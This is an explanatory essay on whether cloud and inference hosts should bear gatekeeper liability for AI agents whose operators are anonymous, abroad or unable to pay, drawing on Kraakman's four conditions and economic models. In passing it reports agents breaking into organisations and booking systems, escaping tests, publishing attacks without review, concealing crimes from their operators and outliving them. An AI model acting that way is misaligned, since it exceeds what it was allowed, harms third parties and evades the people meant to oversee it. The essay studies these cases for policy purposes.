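# Making compute hosts liable as gatekeepers for AI agents whose operators escape accountability

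## AI agents, their hosts, and operators who cannot be held to account

Gatekeeper liability for compute hosts would give companies that rent out computers, or run AI models for paying customers, legal duties over what AI agents do with those services. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or spending money, with little human direction. When an agent does harm, the obvious party to pursue is its operator, the person or organisation that set it running and gave it its goal. The case for making hosts liable rests on operators who cannot be pursued because they hide their names, live beyond the reach of the courts or own nothing worth seizing. Some agents may also keep running after everyone has stopped directing them.

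Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, explains in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that tort law compensates people for wrongs done by a person or corporation that answers to a court, and that an AI agent may have no such person or corporation behind it. The problem became pressing in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and broke into other organisations, as Stan reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026).

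### Who controls what

An operator might tell an AI agent to find seats for sold-out theatre shows and sell them at a profit, and the agent might break into a theatre's booking system to free some up. Something similar has apparently happened on a smaller scale. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a user in Australia asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

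The ticket agent runs on a model trained by a developer, which is a company or group. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the training in stages. The model first learns to predict text. The developer then rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, so that the model follows instructions and ethical rules, and also rewards it for reaching goals that a computer can check, such as working code. This training gives the model tendencies but doesn't guarantee how it will behave. The paper compares the model to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but still thinks the bedroom is allowed. The developer also decides how to release the model. It can keep the model on machines it controls and sell access, or it can publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. A developer that publishes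 the parameters can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

The operator picks the model, writes standing instructions, connects tools such as a browser, an email account and a payment card, and states the goal. The model reads these along with stored memories and often long instructions from the model's provider, so the operator never fully determines what the agent will do. Still, the operator has the most direct control of anyone in the chain, because they set the budget, decide which accounts the agent can use, and choose whether a person reviews its actions before they take effect. *Acting with AI* (2026) examines the case of an agent that turned criticism into a personal attack and published it without human review. In its analysis, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and on any warning signs they ignored.

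The agent also needs a computer that stays on, so the operator rents a server from a cloud host, which leaves the choice of software to the customer. The server runs a fairly ordinary program that sends the goal to the model, receives a proposed next step, carries it out, reports the result to the model and repeats the cycle. The cloud host controls the account, the machine and the network connection, and can refuse or cut off any of them, but it does not write the instructions or choose the model.

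The model itself usually runs somewhere else, with an inference host, a business that runs a model and sells its outputs, normally through a programming interface that other software can call. The ticket agent calls this company each time it needs a next step. The inference host decides which models to offer, which filters to put around them and which customers to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models, so they are both developers and inference hosts, while any firm with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model it did not train. "Compute host" covers both cloud hosts and inference hosts. An operator who downloads an open-weight model onto a rented server needs only the cloud host, and an operator with enough hardware at home needs neither.

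If the theatre wants its money back, it is far from clear which of these parties owes it. Axios notes that responsibility can fall on the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user, and that open models running in the cloud make responsibility even harder to divide. Legal debate has mostly left out the host. Srinivasan (2026) observes that the debate is premised on a chain of developer, deployer (the business that builds the model into a product) and user. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill aimed at operators and developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

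Lawmakers have made more progress against the excuse that the machine acted by itself. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar position from a Stanford white paper, which argues that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Both help a theatre that has a defendant to sue, but they help much less if it cannot find one or if the defendant cannot pay.

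### Why some operators have little to fear

Liability deters people by making them expect to pay. Suppose the break-in costs the theatre $100,000, and the operator could have prevented it by spending $2,000 on safeguards. An operator who expects to bear the whole loss will spend the $2,000. But an operator who owns only $5,000, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will trace the agent, expects to lose $500 and has no financial reason to buy the safeguards. Lawyers call a person judgment-proof when a court award against them is worth little or nothing. Here the term covers anonymous and distant operators as well as poor ones, since the victim goes unpaid in each case.

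The causes need separating, though, because they call for different remedies. Lack of assets defeats a claim for compensation, but a prosecutor can still seek a prison sentence for a known offender with no money. Agents may make operators without assets more common, since one person with modest means can now set off actions that would once have taken a staff. Some operators may also only appear to lack assets. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) warns that agents could use complicated financial arrangements to protect their principals' assets from creditors (a principal is the person an agent acts for).

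Courts cannot make an operator pay compensation or send them to prison if nobody can identify them. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an agent risks liability, so even honest users would prefer its actions to be hard to trace to them. Hiding is also easy. They reckon that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a gang whose agent extorts cryptocurrency from a member of an online forum and passes the money on through a mixer, a service that obscures where funds came from. The agent's memory could be erasable, and it would have no selfish reason to trade evidence for a lighter sentence, as a human accomplice might. It could even conceal its crimes from the gang, which could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

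The theatre's lawyers may know the name and address of an operator abroad and still be unable to hold the operator to account, because their court has no power over the operator or because the courts where the operator keeps money will not enforce the judgment. Criminal punishment then depends on cooperation between governments.

An agent can keep running after people have stopped directing it. Weinstock describes "set it and forget it" agents, which were once given a task and are still running, and likens them to stray dogs. An operator might also die while a card on file keeps paying for the server. Weinstock, whom Farrar (2026) also interviewed for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, expects agents to delegate work across thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct who caused what. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that an agent could pick up a harmful strategy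 on a platform where it interacts with thousands of others, each with a different developer and user.

It is hard to say how many ownerless agents exist, and the evidence so far is thin. Weinstock gives examples of harm, such as mass deletion of emails and theft from a cryptocurrency wallet, but calls them "relatively limited and trivial". A victim cannot easily tell an agent with no owner from one whose owner is hiding. Farrar offers the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the ownerless scenario, but the company behind those agents was known and solvent. A hidden operator still has to open accounts and pay bills, which gives hosts something to check, whereas a truly ownerless agent might pay its bills from funds it controls.

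### Why the victim cannot sue the agent

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can be liable. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by legal experts on unintended harms, starts from the same premise. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement, published in July 2026, concludes that English law can generally deal with such harms without a new regime for AI. A year earlier, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which also looked at criminal and public law, had been less confident. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's warning of situations in which "no natural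 or legal person is liable".

Some scholars would hold agents themselves responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating agents as "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans, with assets that a court could seize. They argue that the law punishes workers as well as employers because an employer often cannot foresee or prevent a worker's crime, and that owners of agents will be in the same position. But an operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to register such a company. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they name access to compute as one of the chokepoints where regulators could require registration, so even their scheme may depend on compute hosts.

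### The legal terms

The table defines the terms that matter most in arguments about hosts. Most of the examples return to the ticket agent and the theatre.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-post liability | Payment or punishment that follows harm | A court orders the operator to compensate the theatre |
| Ex-ante duty | An obligation to take precautions, whether or not harm follows | A regulator fines a cloud host for skipping identity checks, though no customer did any damage |
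| Strict liability | Liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care | The host pays the theatre although it vetted the operator properly |
| Negligence | Liability only for failing to take reasonable care | The host pays because it ignored the theatre's warning that the attack came from its server |
| Residual liability | Liability for the part of the harm that the main wrongdoer does not pay | The operator pays $5,000 of the $100,000 loss and the host pays $95,000 |
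| Safe harbour | A rule that frees an intermediary from liability if it meets stated conditions | Under US copyright law, a web host that promptly removes pirated files on notice, and meets some other conditions, owes no damages |
| Customer identification, or know-your-customer (KYC) | Checking who a customer is before serving them | A US bank takes a name, address, date of birth and identification number before opening a personal account |

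Lawyers still dispute whether strict liability or negligence should govern AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness while the industry is still working out what careful practice is. Anyone suing a host for negligence would have the same problem, because a court would first have to decide what a reasonable host does about a customer's agent. Legislators can instead impose strict liability by statute. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties, where the model's conduct would have been negligent, tortious or criminal in a human.

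Safe harbours are part of an older debate about the liability of intermediaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, contrasts the phone company, which is not liable for what callers say, with the newspaper, which is liable for what it chooses to print. A cloud host looks more like the phone company. An inference host is harder to classify, because its machines produce the text that the agent acts on. Schneier notes that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, treating them as the company's own expression. A court would not necessarily reach the same conclusion about a firm that sells outputs to a customer whose software then acts on them.

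### Paying for harm and preventing it

Making a host pay for harm and requiring it to take precautions are separate policies, though people often discuss them as one. Axios groups regulators' fines with court damages as ways to make companies pay for harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes senior figures around the US administration who prefer existing liability law to new rules. Yet in October 2026 the administration's AI task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, and the disclosure requirement is a rule of conduct.

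Under a pure payment policy, the host owes the theatre whatever the operator fails to pay, and the host decides how to avoid that liability. It might check identities, watch for signs of attack, raise prices or turn away risky customers. The government does not need to know which of these works best. The policy works only if the host has enough money to pay and someone can trace the attack to its machines.

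Under a precaution policy, the regulator instead specifies a step, such as checking every customer's identity, and can punish a host for skipping it even before anyone is hurt. But the theatre receives nothing from the fine, and a host that has completed the required check has little reason to monitor what the customer does. The regulator also has to choose the right step while agents and the ways of misusing them change quickly.

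The two can work together. A safe harbour links them by excusing a host from payment if it took the listed precautions. Negligence links them more loosely, because the court decides only after the harm which precautions the host should have taken.

### The host as gatekeeper

For liability purposes, a gatekeeper is a third party that can stop misconduct by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Compute seems to be such a service. Weinstock calls the lack of computing power and hardware the only thing restraining agents, and Arbel and colleagues note that an AI cannot run without compute. This applies both to agents with no owner and to agents whose operators are hiding abroad.

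EU competition law uses "gatekeeper" in a quite different sense. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* names Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under that law, and Kitson (2026), in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*, reports that the two companies have six months to comply. The label brings competition rules, such as unbundling services and making them work with rivals' services, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. Its aim is, roughly, to open the two companies' services to competitors. It does not make Amazon or Microsoft responsible for policing their customers for wrongdoing, as gatekeeper liability would.

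A gatekeeper's ability to stop misconduct does not by itself justify a legal duty to do so. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for when gatekeeper liability makes sense. Lawmakers now have to decide when duties on compute hosts would prevent more harm than suing or punishing someone afterwards, without overburdening honest customers. They can learn from the record of card networks, auditors, company-formation agents and web hosts, which have all faced pressure to police the people they serve.

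## Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability

Reinier Kraakman, a professor at Harvard Law School, developed the theory of gatekeeper liability in two articles. The first, *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984), deals partly with companies that cannot pay for the harm they do. The law can cover some of the shortfall by also holding liable the outsiders a company depends on, such as its accountants. According to a passage quoted in *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007), this should work because companies must sometimes employ "incorruptible outsiders" to gain legitimacy or expertise, or because the law requires it, and these outsiders have less to gain and more to lose from a misleading report than the company's managers do.

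Two years later, in *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked more generally when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. The article concentrates on people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Its opening examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without the right to work.

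Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions from the 1986 article. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state could realistically impose do not deter it.
2. Private incentives to police the misconduct are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whichever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
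4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, because policing duties can cause friction between a gatekeeper and its honest customers. None of the four conditions concerns compensation. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, treats compensating victims who have no other source of relief as a secondary function of gatekeeper liability. The theatre in the earlier example might care mostly about compensation, but under Kraakman's conditions its loss alone does not justify a duty on the host.

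### Misconduct that penalties do not deter

A state can deter someone by raising the penalty or the chance of catching them. According to Hu, Kraakman saw a role for gatekeepers where both are too costly, because the misconduct is expensive to detect or prosecute, or because penalties can only be so severe. His article covers wrongdoers who are hard to identify, who have few assets, or who cannot weigh their own interests, for instance because they are drunk.

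A state has few ways to deter the operator of the ticket agent. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the $2,000 safeguards are worth buying only if the penalty is above $20,000, and the operator has just $5,000. With a $5,000 penalty, the police would have to catch more than four in ten such operators. Prison might work where a fine doesn't, but only for operators the police can find. An agent with no operator is closer to the case of the drunk, since no person is weighing the penalty. Hu points out that Kraakman did not discuss wrongdoers abroad, who are also central to the argument about compute hosts.

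The condition also requires the misconduct to be serious, and stealing a place in a fitness class probably isn't serious enough. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on how much serious harm AI agents cause on behalf of operators whom no realistic penalty would deter. Harm caused by agents whose operators are known and solvent doesn't count, however alarming it is.

### Too little private incentive

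A gatekeeper may already have commercial reasons to turn wrongdoers away, and then a legal duty adds cost but little protection. The usual example is an investment bank that sells a company's new shares to the public. Gerner-Beuerle (2009), citing Kraakman, explains in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* that if the bank presents a weak company as a strong one, investors lose money and stop trusting the bank. They will then buy the next company's shares from it only at a discount, even if that company is sound, and companies will pay the bank lower fees.

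Gerner-Beuerle adds that reputation protects investors only in a competitive market where customers can tell careful firms from careless ones. He doubts that auditing is competitive enough. When he wrote, four firms audited about 80 per cent of public companies in the United States and Europe.

The mechanism seems to work poorly for compute hosts. A careless bank hurts investors, whom it needs as buyers next time. The theatre was never going to buy anything from the operator's cloud host, so its loss need not reduce the host's business. Hosts do have other reasons to screen customers. A customer who hides their name may be paying with a stolen card, and attacks launched from a host's machines can cause trouble for the host.

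Even a conscientious host may see little point in being stricter than its rivals, because turning an operator away prevents no harm if another host accepts them. Hu similarly observes that people have little incentive to protect personal data that many others also hold and do not protect. The open questions are how much screening hosts do without any legal duty, and whether it protects outsiders or mainly the hosts.

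### Wrongdoers who can go elsewhere

The reliability condition requires the gatekeeper to be both able and willing to stop the misconduct. Its ability depends on how badly the wrongdoer needs its service. Hu quotes Kraakman's remark that gatekeepers usually supply a specialised good, service or certification that is essential for the wrongdoing to succeed. The gatekeeper's willingness depends on what it stands to gain by ignoring the misconduct. Cunningham notes that a gatekeeper with many clients has little reason to risk its reputation for any one of them. A large cloud host fits that description, but a small host that sells mainly to customers who want to avoid scrutiny does not.

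Determined wrongdoers will look for a lax supplier, so even one can make many strict ones ineffective. Kraakman wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), that success against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers".

Employers are a discouraging example of gatekeepers in immigration enforcement. If one employer turns away a worker without papers, the worker can apply to another, and an employer who wants cheap labour has a reason not to examine documents too closely. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a law review article, describes a "chronic failure" of efforts to enlist employers. It proposes giving informants, and even the targeted wrongdoers, incentives to monitor whether employers comply.

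Some wrongdoers can do without a gatekeeper. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software, and that the newest networks often had no central service to shut down. He expected the pressure to shift to the people who wrote the software. Similarly, if an operator runs an AI agent at home on an open-weight model, there is no compute host for a regulator to reach, and governments might turn to the developer that published the model.

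An operator refused by one host could also try another, perhaps in a different country, or use access stolen from someone else's account. It is unclear how expensive or slow each of these routes would be, or how much worse the available models would be. A route with serious drawbacks would still deter some operators, and Kraakman asked for prevention to be reliable, which need not mean perfect.

### Detection at reasonable cost

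Accountants and lawyers are plausible gatekeepers because their ordinary work already includes reading the documents that would reveal a fraud. Cunningham cites this easy access to information as one justification for their duties, and quotes Kraakman's 1984 description of a "private monitoring service on behalf of the capital markets". A fraudulent company also needs electricity, but its electricity supplier would have to investigate from scratch to find the fraud.

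It is unclear whether a compute host is more like the accountant or the electricity supplier. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that compute providers largely already have non-confidential information showing what type of work a customer is doing, such as training or running a large model, and how much computing power it has used. That information could help a government oversee the most powerful AI systems, but it would be of little use in detecting a break-in at a theatre. The ticket agent's model runs on an inference host's machines, so its cloud host may see only a small program that sends and receives messages. To learn more, the cloud host would have to read those messages, and its customers would lose some privacy.

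Mistakes add to the cost. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, ten of whom run harmful agents, and adopts a test that catches nine of the ten but also flags one honest customer in a hundred. It would flag about 1,000 honest customers to find nine harmful ones, and would then have to pay to investigate everyone flagged or cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. The factual question is whether any affordable test does much better.

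Legal rules must also be able to induce the gatekeeper to look for misconduct, and some rules discourage it from looking. Zittrain describes two early American cases about online defamation. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and found it not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter. In 1995 another court gave its competitor Prodigy the heavier responsibilities of a publisher because Prodigy screened users' posts. The court accepted that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996, but anyone drafting a duty for hosts still faces the problem, because a rule based on what a host knows gives the host a reason to learn less.

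The Prodigy case also shows that two of the conditions tend to conflict. A firm that already screens its customers could take on a legal duty at low cost, but it least needs one. The best candidate for liability could detect misconduct at low cost but would have little reason of its own to try.

### Refusing entry, supervising and reporting

Kraakman distinguished between "bouncers" and "chaperones". As Zittrain explains them, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some fairly simple test, while a chaperone has a long and close relationship with a client and can monitor and influence what the client does. An employer who checks a job applicant's papers is a bouncer. A lawyer who works with a company for months on a share sale is closer to a chaperone.

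The difference matters for AI agents because a bouncer can act only on what it can see when an operator opens an account. The operator of the ticket agent might sign up under a real name, with a valid card and no intention of breaking into anything, and the agent might attack the theatre three weeks later. An identity check would not have stopped the attack, although it would have told the theatre whom to sue. Checking new customers also doesn't help with an agent that has outlived its operator, because the account is already open. Refusing entry works best against operators who are identifiably bad from the start, so hosts also need to supervise running agents to deal with those that go wrong later.

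A cloud host looks more like a bouncer. It can check a customer before renting out a server and close the account after a complaint, but it may know very little about what the customer's software is doing, even after years of hosting it.

An inference host has better information for supervising an agent. The ticket agent calls it before every step, so the plan to break into the booking system may pass through its machines in plain words. The host could refuse that request and still serve the customer's others, which is closer to chaperoning. But its customer may be a business that passes on requests from thousands of users, in which case the host doesn't know whose conversations it is supervising. An agent could also spread its work across several inference hosts, so that each sees only fragments that look harmless.

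The two hosts may need each other's information. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that several gatekeepers usually watch over each business transaction and depend on one another, and that legal scholars have wrongly assumed there is only one. With the ticket agent, the cloud host might see a burst of traffic to the theatre's website while the inference host sees the reasoning behind it. Each host might find nothing suspicious in the part it sees.

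In Cunningham's account, a gatekeeper tries to prevent a wrong by withholding support and may keep what it knows confidential, whereas a whistleblower tells the authorities or the public. Someone who breaches a duty to report is liable for not reporting, while a gatekeeper that fails in its duty can be liable for the client's own violation. One person can have both duties. For example, a US auditor whose client refuses to correct illegal acts must resign and disclose them.

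A host that only reported the ticket agent to the police would leave it running, and the police might never reach an operator abroad. Cutting off the server would interrupt the attack, at least for a time. A report could still help if it reached other hosts, because the operator would probably open an account with one of them next.

### Does it work better than direct liability?

Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper regimes are "difficult if not impossible to justify", at least to policymakers who are wary of new liability. These regimes supplement the liability of the individuals and companies that do wrong, so defending them requires showing that the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would. That depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish. Judging by the four factual questions about compute hosts, he seems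 right about the difficulty.

However, Tuch writes about law firms, investment banks and accountants with corporate clients. These clients can be found and usually have assets, so direct liability already deters some of them, and it is hard to measure how much deterrence a gatekeeper adds. When nobody can find the operator, direct liability deters almost nothing, so a duty on hosts would not have to deter much to improve on it.

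That reply only partly succeeds. A duty on hosts would apply to all their customers, the great majority of whom can probably be identified and sued. The burden would therefore fall on everyone, while the benefits would come from a minority of unknown size. A fair comparison must also include developer liability, since developers may be easier to find than operators and better able to pay. The case for host duties is stronger if hosts can focus on customers who are hard to identify than if they must put every customer through the same checks.

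Tuch doesn't treat the lack of proof as decisive. He supports a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator in return for some immunity. He also suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information, since they may not suspect anything until they have done so. Sharing information would suit a cloud host and an inference host serving the same agent.

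### Is it fair to the gatekeeper?

In *Beware of the Watchdog* (2017), Miguel Alzola questions the moral basis of holding gatekeepers such as auditors, corporate lawyers and securities analysts liable, and asks why the law should target intermediaries instead of the people who commit the wrong. Supporters usually defend gatekeeper liability by pointing to its good consequences. Alzola argues that it may be objectionable because it is unfair, and that it may not be justified by its consequences either.

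In the theatre's case, making the cloud host pay $95,000 because the operator has only $5,000 can seem unfair. The host did not break into the booking system or profit from the stolen seats, and it may have had no way of knowing about either.

Liability is easier to defend as fair if the host pays only when it has failed to take a reasonable precaution. The host is then paying for its own omission, and most businesses have the same legal duty. Strict liability is harder to defend. A supporter could say that the host earns money from renting to strangers and can spread the losses over all its customers, but honest customers would then pay for what the operator did.

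Another possible answer is to give blame a smaller role. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if culpability were the main test, people who design and operate AI agents might escape liability by pointing to the agents' autonomy. It describes a more pragmatic test, which considers each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. That test is meant for those who design, deploy and use agents, so applying it to hosts would extend it. A large host would do well on resources, but its ability to prevent harm remains uncertain.

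Cunningham offers evidence that the threat of liability can discourage useful work. Auditors have long resisted committing to look for fraud, and lawyers have resisted investigating companies before share sales, partly because showing they could do this would expose them to claims. A host might avoid developing tools for spotting harmful agents for the same reason. A law could counter this by penalising hosts that fail to look, regardless of what they know. Cunningham would rather add rewards for gatekeepers who do the job well. Rewards would also partly answer the fairness objection, since the public would be paying hosts for protection it had asked them to provide.

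## What economic models say about making a host pay

Kraakman's conditions concern whether a gatekeeper should have a duty, not how much it should pay if it fails. Economists have studied the amount using models of people who cannot pay for the harm they do and businesses that could stop them. These models are mainly useful for working out which quantities affect the amount and in which direction. They don't produce a damages figure that a court could use, because most of those quantities are unknown for compute hosts.

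### Liability or regulation

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a dangerous activity: whether private parties or the government know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

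Liability has the advantage when businesses know more about their risks than regulators do, since a business that expects to pay for harm can choose precautions that no regulator would have thought of. Liability is often cheaper to run too, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation has the advantage when people cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued, and both are true of an anonymous operator with no money. But a regulator that cannot find the operator cannot enforce safety rules against them either. The host is easier to find, usually has more money, and probably knows more about its customers than the government does, so both liability and regulation should work better on hosts than on such operators.

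In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell compares the two approaches formally. Regulation falls short in his model because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. He concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Too little care and too many agents

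Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines what people do when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In the model, more care lowers the chance of an accident, and the best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who cares only about money instead minimises the cost of care plus what they expect to pay, which is less than the expected harm.

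Suppose an AI agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and its operator could halve that chance with $2,000 worth of effort. The effort is worthwhile for society because it cuts expected harm from $10,000 to $5,000. But under strict liability, an operator with only $30,000 would cut their own expected payment from $3,000 to $1,500, so they don't make the effort.

Negligence works better here because an operator who takes proper care owes nothing. The same $2,000 of effort therefore saves them $3,000. Shavell shows that, in general, people start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. But negligence would not lead an operator with only $5,000 to spend the $2,000, since doing so could save them at most $500.

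The second problem is that people do risky things too often. An operator who expects to pay $3,000 in damages has reason to run an agent that earns $4,000, even though the agent causes $10,000 of expected harm. A negligence rule doesn't fix this, because a careful operator pays nothing for the harm that still happens.

One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, people with full insurance have no reason to take care. Another is a minimum level of assets, which would exclude people who could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) repeats the concern that both requirements could keep people with few assets out of activities they should be able to take part in. A student running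 a harmless agent would be one of them. The host would probably also have to check the insurance or assets before the agent started.

Another remedy is to make a third party liable. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the third party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Large hosts have enough assets at stake for most kinds of harm. Their control is less certain, because they can switch an agent off but may not know when they should.

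Economists have often used "judgment-proof" for both injurers who hide and injurers who are poor, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two cases. If courts catch one rich operator in ten, they could in principle restore deterrence by making that one pay ten times the harm. But multiplying the damages has no effect on an operator who has no assets left to take.

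### A platform with safe and harmful customers

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a business that can keep harmful customers out, such as a social network or online marketplace. To apply the model to compute, one can treat the host as the platform, operators as the firms that pay to use it, and anyone an agent might harm as the people at risk.

The platform has two types of customer. Harmful customers gain more from the service than safe ones do, but they cause more harm than they gain, so society would be better off without them. Customers know which type they are. The platform doesn't, though it can pay to screen them. For each customer who applies, its profit is:

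Π(e) = (1 − e)λ(p − θ_b w_p) + (1 − λ)(p − θ_g w_p) − c(e)

Here λ is the share of customers who are harmful, e is the fraction of them that screening catches, and p is the price. A harmful customer causes harm with probability θ_b and a safe one with the lower probability θ_g. The platform pays w_p each time harm happens, and c(e) is the cost of screening. The first term is the profit on harmful customers that screening misses, and the second is the profit on safe ones.

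When the platform blocks a harmful customer, it loses the price p but avoids an expected liability payment of θ_b w_p. Without liability, the platform would only lose p by blocking the customer, so it would not screen even if screening were free.

If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, the platform doesn't need to be liable, because harmful customers would owe more than they gain and would stay away. But when customers are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all that harm, harmful customers are willing to pay the platform more than safe ones. Any price high enough to drive them out would drive out the safe customers first. The platform therefore has to find and block harmful customers, and Hua and Spier show that making it liable for at least part of the unpaid harm gives it a reason to do so.

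The analysis also covers retail platforms, where people choose whether to buy from the firms. If buyers can see how well a platform screens firms and would bear all the harm themselves, they pay less for goods on a dangerous platform. The platform then has its own reason to screen, so liability is unnecessary. That incentive doesn't protect a theatre whose booking system an agent attacks, because the theatre never chose to deal with the agent.

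### Working out the charge

In the model, the best amount for the host to pay can be less than the harm the operator leaves unpaid. Suppose a host charges $100 and its servers cost nothing to run. Safe customers each gain $100 from the service and cause expected harm of $1. Two per cent of customers are harmful. They each gain $150, cause expected harm of $500 and can pay for none of it.

| Who is deciding | Gain from blocking one harmful customer | Loss | Net gain |
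|---|---|---|---|
| Host with no liability | $0 | $100 in revenue | −$100 |
| Host liable for all the harm | $500 in liability | $100 in revenue | $400 |
| Society | $500 in harm | $150 in benefits from the service | $350 |
| Host liable for 90 per cent of the harm | $450 in liability | $100 in revenue | $350 |

The fully liable host gains $50 more from blocking a harmful customer than society does, because it has no reason to care about the $50 that the customer would have kept after paying for the service. If catching each harmful customer cost $380, the host would pay for the screening, although society would lose $30 each time. An expected charge of $450 removes the $50 gap. Since the harm is uncertain, a court would apply this charge by making the host pay 90 per cent of whatever harm occurs.

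The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on harmful customers gaining $150. If they gained $400, the right charge would be $200, only 40 per cent of the harm. Hua and Spier argue that courts can observe how much firms are able to pay, which their formula requires. But the formula also requires the difference between what harmful and safe customers gain, and a court can hardly get that information from an operator it cannot find.

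A more basic objection to the discount is that Hua and Spier give every party's gains equal weight, including those of the harmful firms. That makes sense for a business that runs a useful agent carelessly, but less for a thief, whose gain is mostly somebody else's loss. If the law does not count the $50 that the harmful customer keeps, society's gain from blocking rises to $400 and the host should pay for all the harm. If an agent has no owner, there also seems to be nobody whose $50 should count. The argument for charging less than the full harm is therefore strongest for careless operators and weakest for criminals, who are the main subject of the debate.

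The example also shows that a little enforcement against operators could drive harmful customers away. Suppose these customers expect to pay 11 per cent of the harm they cause, or $55. The service is then worth $95 to them, while a safe customer, who expects to pay 11 cents, values it at $99.89. If the host charges $99.89, the harmful customers leave without any screening. If it cut the price to $95 to keep them, it would lose more on its 98 safe customers than it would earn from the two harmful ones. So if courts could catch one harmful operator in nine and make them pay in full, host liability would be unnecessary in this example. If harmful customers stood to gain $400, though, they would have to expect to pay about 60 per cent of the harm before they left.

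### Could host liability make operators more careless?

The model so far treats each customer's type as fixed. But operators also choose how careful to be, and a host's liability could affect that choice.

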